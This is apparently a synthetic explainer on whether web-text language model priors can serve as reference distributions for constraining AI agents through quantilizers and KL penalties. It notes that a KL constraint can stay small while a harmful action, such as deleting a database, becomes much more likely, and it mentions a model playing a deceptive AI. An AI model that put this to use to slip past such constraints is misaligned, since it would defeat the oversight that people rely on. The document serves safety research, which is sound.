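# Web-text priors as references for tool calls, code execution and agent trajectories

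## Language-model probabilities as a reference for agent actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model as new input. Some proposals for limiting such an agent require it to stay close to a fixed probability distribution over actions, called the reference or base distribution. The usual candidate is a language model trained mainly on web pages, books and public code. Such a model already assigns a probability to every string of text, and these agents' actions are strings of text. Little published work directly addresses whether those probabilities carry useful information about which commands, API calls and plans are normal or safe.

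### An agent at a shell prompt

Consider an agent with access to a server's command line. An operator wants it to free some space on a full disk so that a software build can run. Given the request and whatever the terminal has printed so far, the language model gives each possible next command a probability. Suppose `df -h`, which prints how full each disk is, gets 0.60, and `du -sh *`, which prints the size of every folder, gets 0.25. The command `rm -rf build`, which deletes compiled files that anyone can regenerate, gets 0.14. The remaining 0.01 goes to `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql`, which deletes the company's database. (A real model spreads its probability over far more than four commands.)

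A tool call is text that a model writes and a program executes, such as a shell command or an API request (a structured message to other software). The harness is the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Each command is an action, and what the terminal prints in reply is an observation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes the same loop with a context that begins with the request and has each output of the machine added to its end, and a policy that maps any context to the next action.

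A language model's probability for a command has a definite value only once the harness is fixed, because the harness determines what input the model receives. It may pass on the last four steps, retrieve older ones or summarize them. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, therefore treat an agent as a pair of a language model and a harness. They scored recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of tool use, with 12 models in 12 harnesses each. Adding a component to the harness changed the relative probabilities of the recorded actions, and the effects of two components were roughly additive.

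A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a command a after a history h is therefore a product over its tokens w₁ to wₙ:

ρ(a | h) = ρ(w₁ | h) · ρ(w₂ | h, w₁) · … · ρ(wₙ | h, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If the model gives `df` a probability of 0.75, then ` -h` 0.90, then the end of the line 0.89, the whole command gets their product, about 0.60. The logarithm of the product, the log-likelihood, is easier to handle because it is a sum. Long actions therefore get small probabilities. A forty-word note describing a code change has a minuscule probability even where writing such a note is the most routine thing to do, because the model divides its probability among thousands of wordings. The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the standard calculation scores only one of them, which Fujikawa and colleagues list among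 their limitations.

### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to the reference. With q = 1, it imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions that the reference can produce.

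The attraction is a guarantee that holds without knowledge of what might go wrong. Write π(a) for the quantilizer's probability of an action and ρ(a) for the reference's. Inside the top fraction the quantilizer divides the reference's probability by q, below it the probability is zero, and an action on the border gets whatever is left over. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the proof that in every case π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of an action, a quantity that the designers may be unable to write down. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions gives

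Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(a) c(a)

The expected cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the reference. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. No other policy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. A policy that gave some action a a probability above ρ(a)/q would break the bound for a cost function concentrated on that action, so the best policy within the bound assigns the highest-ranked actions probability up to that limit.

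In the full-disk example, where utility is the share of the disk that a command frees, a 0.1-quantilizer runs `rm -rf build` with probability 0.90 and deletes the database with probability 0.10. If losing the database costs 100 and everything else costs nothing, the reference has an expected cost of 1 and the quantilizer has an expected cost of 10, exactly the maximum the theorem allows. No administrator would accept that risk. The theorem limits the quantilizer's expected cost only relative to the reference's, so the bound's usefulness depends on how small the reference's expected cost is.

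Carey splits the true objective into an explicit reward, which the agent has, and an implicit one, which it lacks. A quantilizer has the best guarantee when the implicit reward can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better. If the implicit reward is unlimited in both directions, only imitation of the reference retains a guarantee. If there is a limit to how much worse it can make an action, either imitation or plain optimization does better. In a related post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey judges that fully general autonomous tasks fit the unlimited case, since their actions can have complex downstream effects. A limited task on one server is a more promising candidate for quantilization.

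Training methods for language models mostly use a different device, a penalty on the KL divergence. This quantity measures, in nats, how far the agent's policy departs from the reference:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The agent then maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence, where a larger β holds it closer:

maximize E[R(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ), with a drawn from π

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the short derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero, which yields R(a) − β(log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π(a) gives

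π(a) = ρ(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference, tilted exponentially towards reward. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s; according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. On that reading the reference is a statement of belief about good actions before any reward comes in, which makes the choice of reference a substantive assumption about the task.

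The two methods treat the disk example differently:

| Command | Utility | Reference | 0.1-quantilizer | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `df -h` | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| `du -sh *` | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| `rm -rf build` | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql` | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

With β = 0.2, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats from the reference, and the quantilizer about 1.9. Yet the tilted policy makes losing the database 37 times as likely as it is under the reference, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. The quantilizer caps the ratio π(a)/ρ(a) for every action, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so the divergence can be small even if one action's ratio is large. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the two methods through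 a family of divergences with an adjustable order. At order 1 the divergence is KL, and at infinite order, where only the largest ratio counts, the optimal policy is approximately a quantilizer.

Both methods leave an action at probability zero if the reference gives it probability zero. That would be a strong protection, but a standard language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so in practice the reference doesn't rule out any action.

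### From one command to a whole run

Freeing the disk may take a dozen commands, each chosen in the light of earlier output. Let hₜ stand for the history up to step t, comprising the task, the observations and the past actions. The probability of a trajectory is then the probability of the task and the first observation, multiplied at each step by two factors: the agent's probability of its action, π(aₜ | hₜ), and the environment's probability of its response, E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). A run of the reference in the same environment has the same form with ρ in place of π. In the ratio of the two, as Fujikawa and colleagues point out, the environment's factors cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of log(π(aₜ | hₜ)/ρ(aₜ | hₜ)) over steps. Averaging that sum over the agent's own runs gives the chain rule:

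KL over whole trajectories = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ) ], with histories hₜ from runs of the agent

The divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) apply this fact to an agent's entire lifetime. They interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence an observer should expect to collect that the agent, rather than the reference, is choosing the actions, when the agent is in fact choosing them. Their constraint is stricter than a limit on the expected sum because it takes the worst case over possible observations.

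The chain rule uses histories that the agent itself reaches, so runs recorded from other agents can only estimate the divergence. Fujikawa and colleagues tested one such estimate by having eight models each attempt 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and then having every model score every run. Distances computed from a fixed pool of those runs ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order as the measured divergence (a rank correlation of 0.95) but overstated its size by a median factor of 7.5. An engineer who wants to hold an agent to a set number of nats needs an accurate size as well as the right order.

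Randomness in the environment calls for some care with the tilted solution. Suppose a cleanup script frees the whole disk half the time and otherwise does nothing, and β is 0.2. Tilting complete trajectories by exp(R/β) would multiply the script's weight by (e⁵ + 1)/2, about 75, as though the agent could also choose that the script succeeds. The agent controls only its own choice, so the correct exponent uses the average utility of 0.5 and the multiplier is e^2.5, about 12. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) keeps the environment's transition probabilities as separate factors next to the prior policy, and arrives at an objective for each step. In that form the optimal policy is

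π(a | h) ∝ ρ(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β)

where Q is the reward expected from the action onwards, net of future KL penalties and averaged over the environment's responses. The tilt acts on the agent's choices and leaves the odds of the world as they are. How the cost bounds behave over many steps is less comfortable, since a quantilizer that samples afresh at each of T steps can raise the probability of a particular run by a factor of (1/q) to the power T.

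### The reference must already contain competent actions

If a quantilizer chooses motor commands for a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee, and its reference is uniform over random commands, nearly every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor. So few samples produce coffee that q has to be tiny. If q is one in a trillion, the cost bound permits a trillion times the reference's expected cost, which is no protection. A model that imitates people steering the robot with a joystick is a far better reference. If those people succeed about half the time, the top quarter of the model's samples consists of successful attempts, so a 0.25-quantilizer outperforms the people while the bound limits its expected cost to four times theirs. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the second reference has better coverage, meaning that it gives non-negligible probability to the good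 actions available.

Carey ran experiments roughly like the joystick one. In one of them, two people produced 3,835 runs of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the explicit reward was how far the robot leaned forward. A reinforcement learner that maximized this reward leaned forward and fell over. A 0.01-quantilizer trained on the human runs did substantially better than plain imitation. On two other tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers beat the optimizer but did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is somewhat overstated.

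Imitation can also fail to provide coverage. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI system that can solve Sudoku, but not the way a human does. When trained to imitate human solvers, it produces a distribution of mostly wrong grids, and a quantilizer built on that distribution will probably fail too, even though the system could have solved the puzzle directly. The same could happen with a model that has read a lot about server administration and reproduces administrators' vocabulary better than their judgement.

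For software agents, the counterpart of the joystick data would be records of people or good agents at work. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests an easier approach than collecting such records: prompt a generative model to write as a good and extremely capable person describing how to accomplish the task, sample several answers, and return the best. The reference is then a web-text prior, the distribution of a language model pretrained on web pages, books and public code, before any training on agent trajectories. The alternative is an agent-tuned reference, a checkpoint that developers have trained further on tool-use or agent trajectories and then hold fixed. Some of that training often happens in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues next-token prediction on selected data. Developers often include agent trajectories in that data because complete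 ones are scarce in ordinary web text.

### Likely, normal and safe

Discussions of references tend to conflate three claims about an action: that it is likely under the model, that it is normal in practice, and that it is safe here. The first is about ρ(a | h), which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute. The second is about what competent people or agents do in such a situation, and establishing it takes records of their work. The third depends on what happens when this command runs on this machine. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* separates safety from choice in its definitions. A policy is a function of the context, but its safety depends on what the machine does with the program it receives, which in that paper means whether the program ever halts.

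An action's probability under a language model can differ from how normal it is in practice, and neither establishes that the action is safe. A company's engineers may type an in-house deployment command every morning, yet a model that has never seen the tool's name may give it almost no probability. A model may also give high probability to a careless fix that forum posts repeat but experienced administrators avoid. Running `rm -rf build` may be both likely and normal, and still delete the only copy of a signed release on a server where somebody stored it in that folder.

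Cohen and colleagues make part of this gap precise by distinguishing a trusted policy, such as that of people who can be relied on to avoid particular bad outcomes, from a base policy that predicts it. An agent can be close to the base policy without being close to the trusted one. Suppose that trusted administrators never delete the database, a model of them gives the deletion a probability of 0.01, and an agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the administrators' divergence from the model is about 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the administrators is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes the database and they never do.

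The quantilizer's guarantee links likelihood to safety by assuming a bound on the reference's average hidden loss. Carey calls demonstrations k-adequate if that average is at most k, and the performance guarantee then allows for a hidden loss of k/q. With human demonstrators, one can argue for some value of k because they carried out the task and others could see how it went. There is no such record for a pretrained model's distribution over shell commands. Estimating its k would require running sampled commands on machines like the one in question and measuring the damage.

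## The case that web text already describes normal actions

A README file lists the commands that install a program, in order. A troubleshooting thread contains an error message, what somebody tried first, and the command that worked. Manuals include warnings about destructive options, and public code includes the scripts that administrators run every night. A model that predicts such documents well must have learned which step usually follows which. On this view, a web-text prior ranks `df -h` above a deletion in the full-disk example because people who write about full disks check disk usage before they delete files. The model would have learned this ordinary procedure without any recordings of agents at work.

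Text also covers far more tools and situations than any set of recorded runs could. People write most instructions for others to follow, often in public, so readers may correct the worst advice. *SoftPipe* (2025), a method for automating data preparation, explicitly assumes that a prior should contain knowledge of which actions are sensible before any reward arrives, and that a model trained on text and code can supply this knowledge. However, SoftPipe's language model assigns probabilities to groups of actions, and each action gets its group's probability. In the disk example, a prior that put all deletions in one group would give deleting the build folder the same probability as deleting the database.

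*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many procedures the web contains. The researchers took 980,000 pages on 14 topics that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides, and used GPT-4.1 to extract goals with ordered lists of steps. Filtering left 351,162 procedures from 189,000 web domains. They set aside 7,000 of these as a test, in which a model writes steps for a given goal and a judge model looks for any failure serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved. Scores rose with model size and the amount of training, and the test already separated models early in pretraining. Deliberately adding test material to a 7-billion-parameter model's training data raised its score by only 3 points, so memorization explains little of the result.

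This is good evidence that models learn ordinary procedure from text, but Chang and colleagues study procedures that a model only has to write down, not those whose correctness depends on running them. Their filters also discard procedures that involve operating a user interface, which is a large part of what agents do. In one of their examples of failure, a model writes a plan for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment. The plan includes notifying the co-owners and signing the transfer, and each step looks normal, but it fails because it omits the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond.

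### Quantilizing over a good person's description

Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* builds a safety proposal on this view. He wants the base distribution for a task to be the distribution of actions a good human would take when attempting it. Since nobody can write that distribution down, he substitutes the model introduced earlier, prompted to write as a good person, and returns the best of 1/q descriptions.

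Returning the best of n draws differs slightly from sampling within the top fraction q, but the same cost bound holds. The procedure can return an action a only if at least one draw produced it, which has probability at most n·ρ(a). When n = 1/q, this limit equals ρ(a)/q, the maximum probability a quantilizer can give the action.

Jermyn himself doubts that the method adds much. The prompt also fits people who only think of themselves as good. With a single draw, the output is about as safe as a human's and no more capable. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the imagined author more able, but also increases the harm the author might do. A biologist's valuable invention, for instance, might also make engineered pandemics more likely. With many draws, the search reaches further into text to which the model assigns low probability. The best description may then come from a character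 more able than anyone alive, or from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good biologist. Selection strength grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so ten bits of selection take about a thousand samples, and Jermyn suspects that a bigger model with longer training would use the computing power better. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

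One reply to the post objects to the comparison, arguing that a quantilizer should be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, but only where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The same commenter worries more about an unsafe training distribution than about the statistics of selection. Another commenter notes that internet text comes without rewards, except where the text implies them, as when a page says that a piece of research won a Nobel prize. If rewards were recorded, one could condition the model on a result in the top 5%. The lack of rewards matters for shell commands because a tutorial rarely includes what happened on its readers' machines.

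For an agent, the larger gap is that Jermyn's prompt produces prose about what someone intends to do. Something else has to turn that prose into commands. The cost bound covers only the choice of description, so a sensible plan to delete old files could still become a command with a mistyped path.

### Games, households and a kitchen robot

Researchers ran into this gap between prose and action when they first used language models to choose actions in games and for robots. Their models were far weaker than current ones, so the results don't show what models can do today, but the experiments do show what the models got from text and what the researchers had to add.

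Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, used a language model to propose commands in text adventure games, which accept only a tiny fraction of possible phrases. They began with GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters trained on web pages. Without further training, it failed to produce commands that the games could parse. They then trained it on 426 transcripts of people playing such games together to produce CALM. In each situation, CALM proposed 30 commands and a reinforcement learner chose among them. On 28 games absent from the transcripts, CALM and the learner together reached an average of 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 5.6% for NAIL, a program with handwritten rules.

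Both kinds of training contributed. The same network reached 6.8% when trained on the transcripts from random weights, without any web text, and 8.1% with web pretraining and only a fifth of the transcripts, although each of these variants had a single training run per game. The model needed some record of actions to use its knowledge from text, but a modest one was apparently enough. The transcripts came from a public website, so some web text was already a record of actions in 2020.

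Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used no training on actions in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. They gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 one example of a household task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task. They sampled several plans and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Ten annotators judged plans for 88 tasks, and on average rated 77.86% of GPT-3's plans and 70.05% of human-written plans correct. However, the people who wrote those plans had used a graphical editor with a fixed set of actions, which limited what they could express.

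VirtualHome, the household simulator, could execute only 7.79% of the plans GPT-3 wrote for it. Some steps didn't follow the required form. Others used words the simulator didn't recognize, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", or were ambiguous, such as "open TV" for switching the television on. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each phrase from GPT-3 with all 47,522 steps the simulator allowed, chose the nearest in meaning (with some weight on the phrase's likelihood), and added the allowed version to the prompt before requesting the next step. They also replaced the prompt's fixed example with the most similar of 204 known tasks. Executability rose to 73.05%, but judged correctness fell to 66.13%. A smaller GPT-3 fine-tuned on action programs reached 66.07% executability and 64.92% correctness. This is a fairly good result for the text-only side, since a large enough model with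 a list of legal actions and a well-chosen example did about as well as a smaller one trained on the actions. Much of the benefit came from the list, since executability dropped to 36.04% when the researchers removed only the translation into allowed steps.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided the translation problem by never letting the model write freely. In their system, SayCan, a kitchen robot had a fixed menu of skills, each with a text label ℓ such as "find a sponge". PaLM, a language model from Google with 540 billion parameters, gave each label a probability as the next step for the user's instruction. SayCan multiplied that by a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed from the robot's current state s:

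score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | instruction, earlier steps) · p(success | s, ℓ)

The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, added it to the list of steps taken, and calculated the scores again. The first factor in each score is a web-text prior restricted to the available skills. The second, a value function, came from reinforcement learning on robot tasks.

Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Raters accepted 67% of plans made using PaLM's probabilities without the value function, and 74% when PaLM wrote its own steps and the system matched each to the nearest skill. The paper's introduction states that grounding nearly doubles performance, which fits these totals only if performance is measured by rejected plans, which fell from 33% to 16%. The value function helped most on the 11 instructions that tested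 knowledge of the robot's situation, where raters accepted 64% of plans with it and 18% without. PaLM could predict that fetching a drink begins with finding one, but it had no input showing that the robot was already holding the can.

Later systems have kept these supports. *PriorZero* (2026) reviews a series of them, in which language models suggest sub-goals for exploration or candidate moves for a tree search. In the ALFWorld household simulation, *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the legal actions in the prompt, extracts one from the model's answer by a simple rule, and picks one at random if the answer contains none. *LaGO* (2026) comes closest to the KL penalty described above. It bases a reinforcement learner's reference on a pretrained language model, but fits that reference to expert demonstrations before using it.

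### From written procedures to tool calls

More recent work moves from household skills to API calls. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, start from the shortage of recorded tool use and the abundance of written procedures, which they found in about 14% of the web passages they sampled. Their pipeline, GEM, converts the second into the first:

1. A classifier keeps passages that describe multi-step operations.
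2. A language model lists the steps and designs API tools to perform them, with typed parameters.
3. GLM-4.6, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes a complete conversation in one pass, including the user's requests, the assistant's tool calls and the tools' replies.
4. A refinement stage makes the conversation harder, with more tools and vaguer requests.

Automatic checks then discard conversations with malformed calls or invented parameter values. For example, GEM turned a passage on photo editing into a conversation in which the assistant asks for a missing file path, refuses a font size outside 8 to 96 points, and tries a second printer after the first fails.

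Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 of these trajectories, which began as ordinary web pages. They tested it on the multi-turn part of BFCL V3, a benchmark in which a model completes 800 tasks by calling Python-based APIs. Accuracy rose from 28.35 to 44.88, above GPT-4.1's 38.88. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 18.00 to 30.25. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the 32B model's average success rose from 43.20 to 55.48 in the retail domain and from 21.00 to 35.50 in the airline domain. A rival model trained on data from the τ²-bench environment scored lower in retail, at 48.03, but higher in airline, at 38.00.

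The experiment shows that web text contains workflows that a more capable model can turn into useful training data. GLM-4.6 wrote the calls, so the experiment doesn't show that a model of those web pages would give the right calls a high probability, which a reference distribution requires. GLM-4.6 also wrote the tools' replies, so no program ran. If anything, the 16.5-point gain from fine-tuning suggests that the starting model's probabilities left a lot of room for improvement. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, was also not a web-text prior, since Alibaba had already post-trained it.

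The ablations partly separate the text's contribution from the teacher's. Without the refinement stage, the 32B model reaches only 32.50, so about three quarters of its gain depends on complications that a model added to the written procedure, compared with about a third for the 8B model. Neither ablation removes the source text. A comparison with conversations that GLM-4.6 made up without any source would show how much the web pages contributed.

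A version of the pipeline that uses a smaller model gives the text-only view more support. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples to convert passages directly into trajectories, then trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on its output. That copy scored 28.38 on BFCL, and 28.50 when the passages came from wikiHow, not far below the 30.25 obtained with GLM-4.6's trajectories. So a small model can easily learn to turn procedures into calls, although it still needs examples of calls to learn from.

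A more direct test would give a base model (one before post-training) a partly completed task and check which command it assigns the highest probability. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) designed such questions for *APTBench*. They collected 489 code repositories from recent machine-learning conferences, extracted the setup commands from each README, and asked for the next command given those before it. An answer to any of these 1,084 questions counts only if it matches the documented command exactly. Another 241 questions ask for the next command in a recorded run of an agent fixing a bug, so the benchmark tests commands both as people document them and as an agent used them. Qin and colleagues ask for one command at a time because, they say, base models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn tasks.

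*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measures the likelihood of agents' actions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Actions by an agent trained with reinforcement learning had a mean negative log-likelihood of 12.20 under the base policy, compared with 10.25 for the base policy's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. The trained agent's individual steps therefore remain plausible under the model it was trained from. This supports the case for web text only if the base policy is a web-text prior, but a model at that stage may already have been trained on agent data.

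### Instructions written for agents

If written procedures carry most of what an agent needs, training on them should compete with training on recorded runs. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, tested this with skill packages, which are folders of reusable instructions for AI agents, often with scripts and reference files. They took 38,040 packages from the public repository ClawHub, about 348 million tokens. Three base models, none of which had yet gone through mid-training, then continued next-token prediction on the packages, on the same number of tokens of general text, or on the same number of tokens of agent trajectories from a collection called AgentBank. A fourth group skipped this stage. Every model then received supervised fine-tuning, either on function calls or on general instructions. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of tool use, one of them APTBench:

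| Base model and fine-tuning | No mid-training | General text | Agent trajectories | Skill packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6B, function calls | 13.85 | 18.20 | 20.62 | 25.40 |
| 1.6B, general instructions | 12.94 | 15.56 | 17.98 | 22.06 |
| 3B, function calls | 21.44 | 25.78 | 28.52 | 38.43 |
| 3B, general instructions | 20.52 | 24.16 | 26.03 | 33.80 |
| 7B, function calls | 28.50 | 33.33 | 44.05 | 53.46 |
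| 7B, general instructions | 26.49 | 30.41 | 41.03 | 45.82 |

Skill packages beat trajectories in all six settings, by 4 to 10 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that packages include explicit information about when a tool applies and what constraints to respect, while a model has to infer this from the record of a single run. Shuffling the files within each package lowered the 1.6B model's score from 22.06 to 16.09. The same model reached 38.60 with a mix of 30% skill packages and 70% general text.

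This is the best evidence that written instructions can substitute for recorded actions, but the comparison isn't quite even. Household tasks make up 44% of AgentBank's tokens, while code, shell and database tasks make up only 11%. Code and software is the largest category among the skill packages, at 36%. Since the benchmarks test tool use, some of the skill packages' advantage may come from their subject matter. All the models were also fine-tuned before the test, so the scores don't measure the probabilities that a model trained only on text would assign.

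Skill packages also differ from ordinary web text. People write them for agents, and they are a very new genre. The number of them on npm, a public registry of software packages, rose from about 170,000 in February 2026 to 1.64 million in June. A crawl from late 2026 could therefore contain much more guidance on tool calls than one from 2022, so the case for a web-text prior may depend a good deal on when the text was collected.

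Both groups claim gains in capability. Xu and colleagues measure whether a model completes its tasks, and don't claim that training makes its calls safer. Sun and colleagues note that their benchmarks don't separately measure unsafe action sequences, and that unsafe instructions may remain in the packages despite screening. A model that learned a workflow from a package with unsafe instructions would also give the workflow's harmful steps a higher probability.

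## The case that the reference must be trained on agent trajectories

A tutorial on clearing a full disk lists the commands to run, but it rarely shows what the terminal printed after each one. An agent spends most of a run reacting to that output. The largest folder may hold backups, a deletion may fail for lack of permission, or the disk may still be full afterwards. Developers who train agents generally hold that natural text contains too few records of such exchanges, so they produce the records themselves. They are writing about agent capability rather than references, but the same shortage would affect a reference. A web-text prior trained on few examples of a command, its output and the next command should give less reliable probabilities as a run goes on.

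Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) write in *Hephaestus* that knowledge of function calling is hard to derive directly from web archives, because agents' instructions and trajectories differ so much from ordinary ones. They cite earlier work for this difference. They drew much of their own training data from web crawls, so their claim makes most sense for raw web text that nobody has searched for relevant pages. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) similarly calls long runs with tool calls "extremely scarce in real-world corpora" and adds that a model without such data explores inefficiently during reinforcement learning. Neither passage gives a count of such data.

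Developers' practice is perhaps better evidence than their writing. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents. These companies have large web crawls and would hardly pay for so much synthetic data if they could find enough real data. This shows that real records are scarce, but not that a model trained on text can't predict an agent's next action at all.

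A more direct argument is that a reference not trained on agent trajectories may rarely produce a successful one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI team, Yandex, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may mainly raise the probability of successful trajectories that the base model can already produce. A quantilizer is limited by design to trajectories its reference can produce. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the reference picks a sensible action with probability 0.70 at each. Only about 0.08% of its runs are sensible throughout, so a quantilizer that selects among whole runs needs a q of about 0.0008, and the cost bound is about 1,250 times the reference's expected cost. If trajectory training raises the probability per step to 0.95, about 36% of runs are sensible throughout and the multiplier falls to about 3.

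### How developers build an agent-tuned checkpoint

The process usually starts with documentation, which describes the available tools and their arguments. Jiang and colleagues collected documentation from more than 1,400 public APIs and action trajectories from over 60 public repositories, then used language models to write more documentation from code. But documentation contains no feedback, so developers also need environments where an agent can act and receive a reply.

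IQuest Research describes a large version of the process in *IQuest-Q1* (2026). IQuest-Q1 is an open model for command-line work with 320 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. Its pretraining data consists of web pages, public code, books, papers and news, and the share of code rises from 40% to 70% in the second stage. A checkpoint frozen at this point would be a web-text prior with an unusual amount of code.

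The agent data enters in mid-training:

1. The developers select existing trajectories as examples of realistic behaviour. Since these cover few kinds of task, they use pretraining documents to widen the range of topics.
2. From these sources and compatible code repositories, they build more than a million containerized instances, each a self-contained environment in which programs really run.
3. An agent attempts every instance.
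4. The developers keep the runs that are valid and complete, and mix them with natural text and question-answer pairs.
5. The model continues next-token prediction on the mixture, in contexts that grow from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning follows, with over 240 billion tokens in one stage and over 50 billion in the next. Its training loss covers the assistant's responses, including tool calls, but not the user's instructions or the tools' output. The model therefore learns the probability of an action given a history, which is the ρ(a | h) that a reference has to supply. IQuest Research then applies reinforcement learning, trains the model to match four specialized expert models, and merges checkpoints. An engineer could freeze a reference after mid-training, after fine-tuning or at the end, and each would give different probabilities.

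Other developers get their environments and actions differently. The LongCat team works backwards for part of its data. It writes small Python programs that act as tools, draws a graph of which tool's output feeds which other tool, samples a valid chain of calls from the graph, and then generates a request that the chain would satisfy. It runs the code and checks the final state of the database to confirm that the chain works. For the K2 model, Kimi had agents interact with simulated environments and simulated users, and used a language model to select training data by judging the results against a rubric.

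*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to invent tools, write tasks and simulate the tools' replies, without running any programs. It produced 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks with known correct calls. The simulator keeps a record of the situation, so a flight-booking tool can reply that no seats are left. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found that 94% were right. If errors occurred independently at that rate, nearly half of ten-call runs would contain at least one wrong reply. That estimate may not hold in practice, because the researchers also filter out unreliable tools and the test calls included deliberate mistakes.

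### How much the model changes

To find a good share of agent data, Jiang and colleagues trained small models of 45 million to 650 million parameters on 50 tokens per parameter. As the share of agent data x went up, they cut general text and code in proportion. They measured the loss L on three function-calling benchmarks and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fitted the curve

L = c + k·x^α

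They report an optimum of about 36% agent data, which they round to equal parts agent data, text and code.

The 36% figure is less precise than it looks. A curve of this form only rises or only falls as x grows, so 36% cannot be its minimum. The figure presumably comes from weighing function calling against general knowledge. The kind of agent data also changed with the amount, because the researchers started with curated material and added pages retrieved from the web to reach higher shares. The agent data includes documentation too, so 36% isn't a recommended share of trajectories. Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter model, used a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, of which about 200 billion, or less than 2%, were trajectories.

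Jiang and colleagues then continued the pretraining of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on their full corpus. They gave the result and the original model the same instruction fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fairly clean:

| Test | Original, base | With agent data, base | Original, fine-tuned | With agent data, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v2, function calls | 17.77 | 25.18 | 62.12 | 70.78 |
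| BFCL-v3, multi-turn part | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| AgentBench, operating-system tasks | 2.8 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 20.8 |

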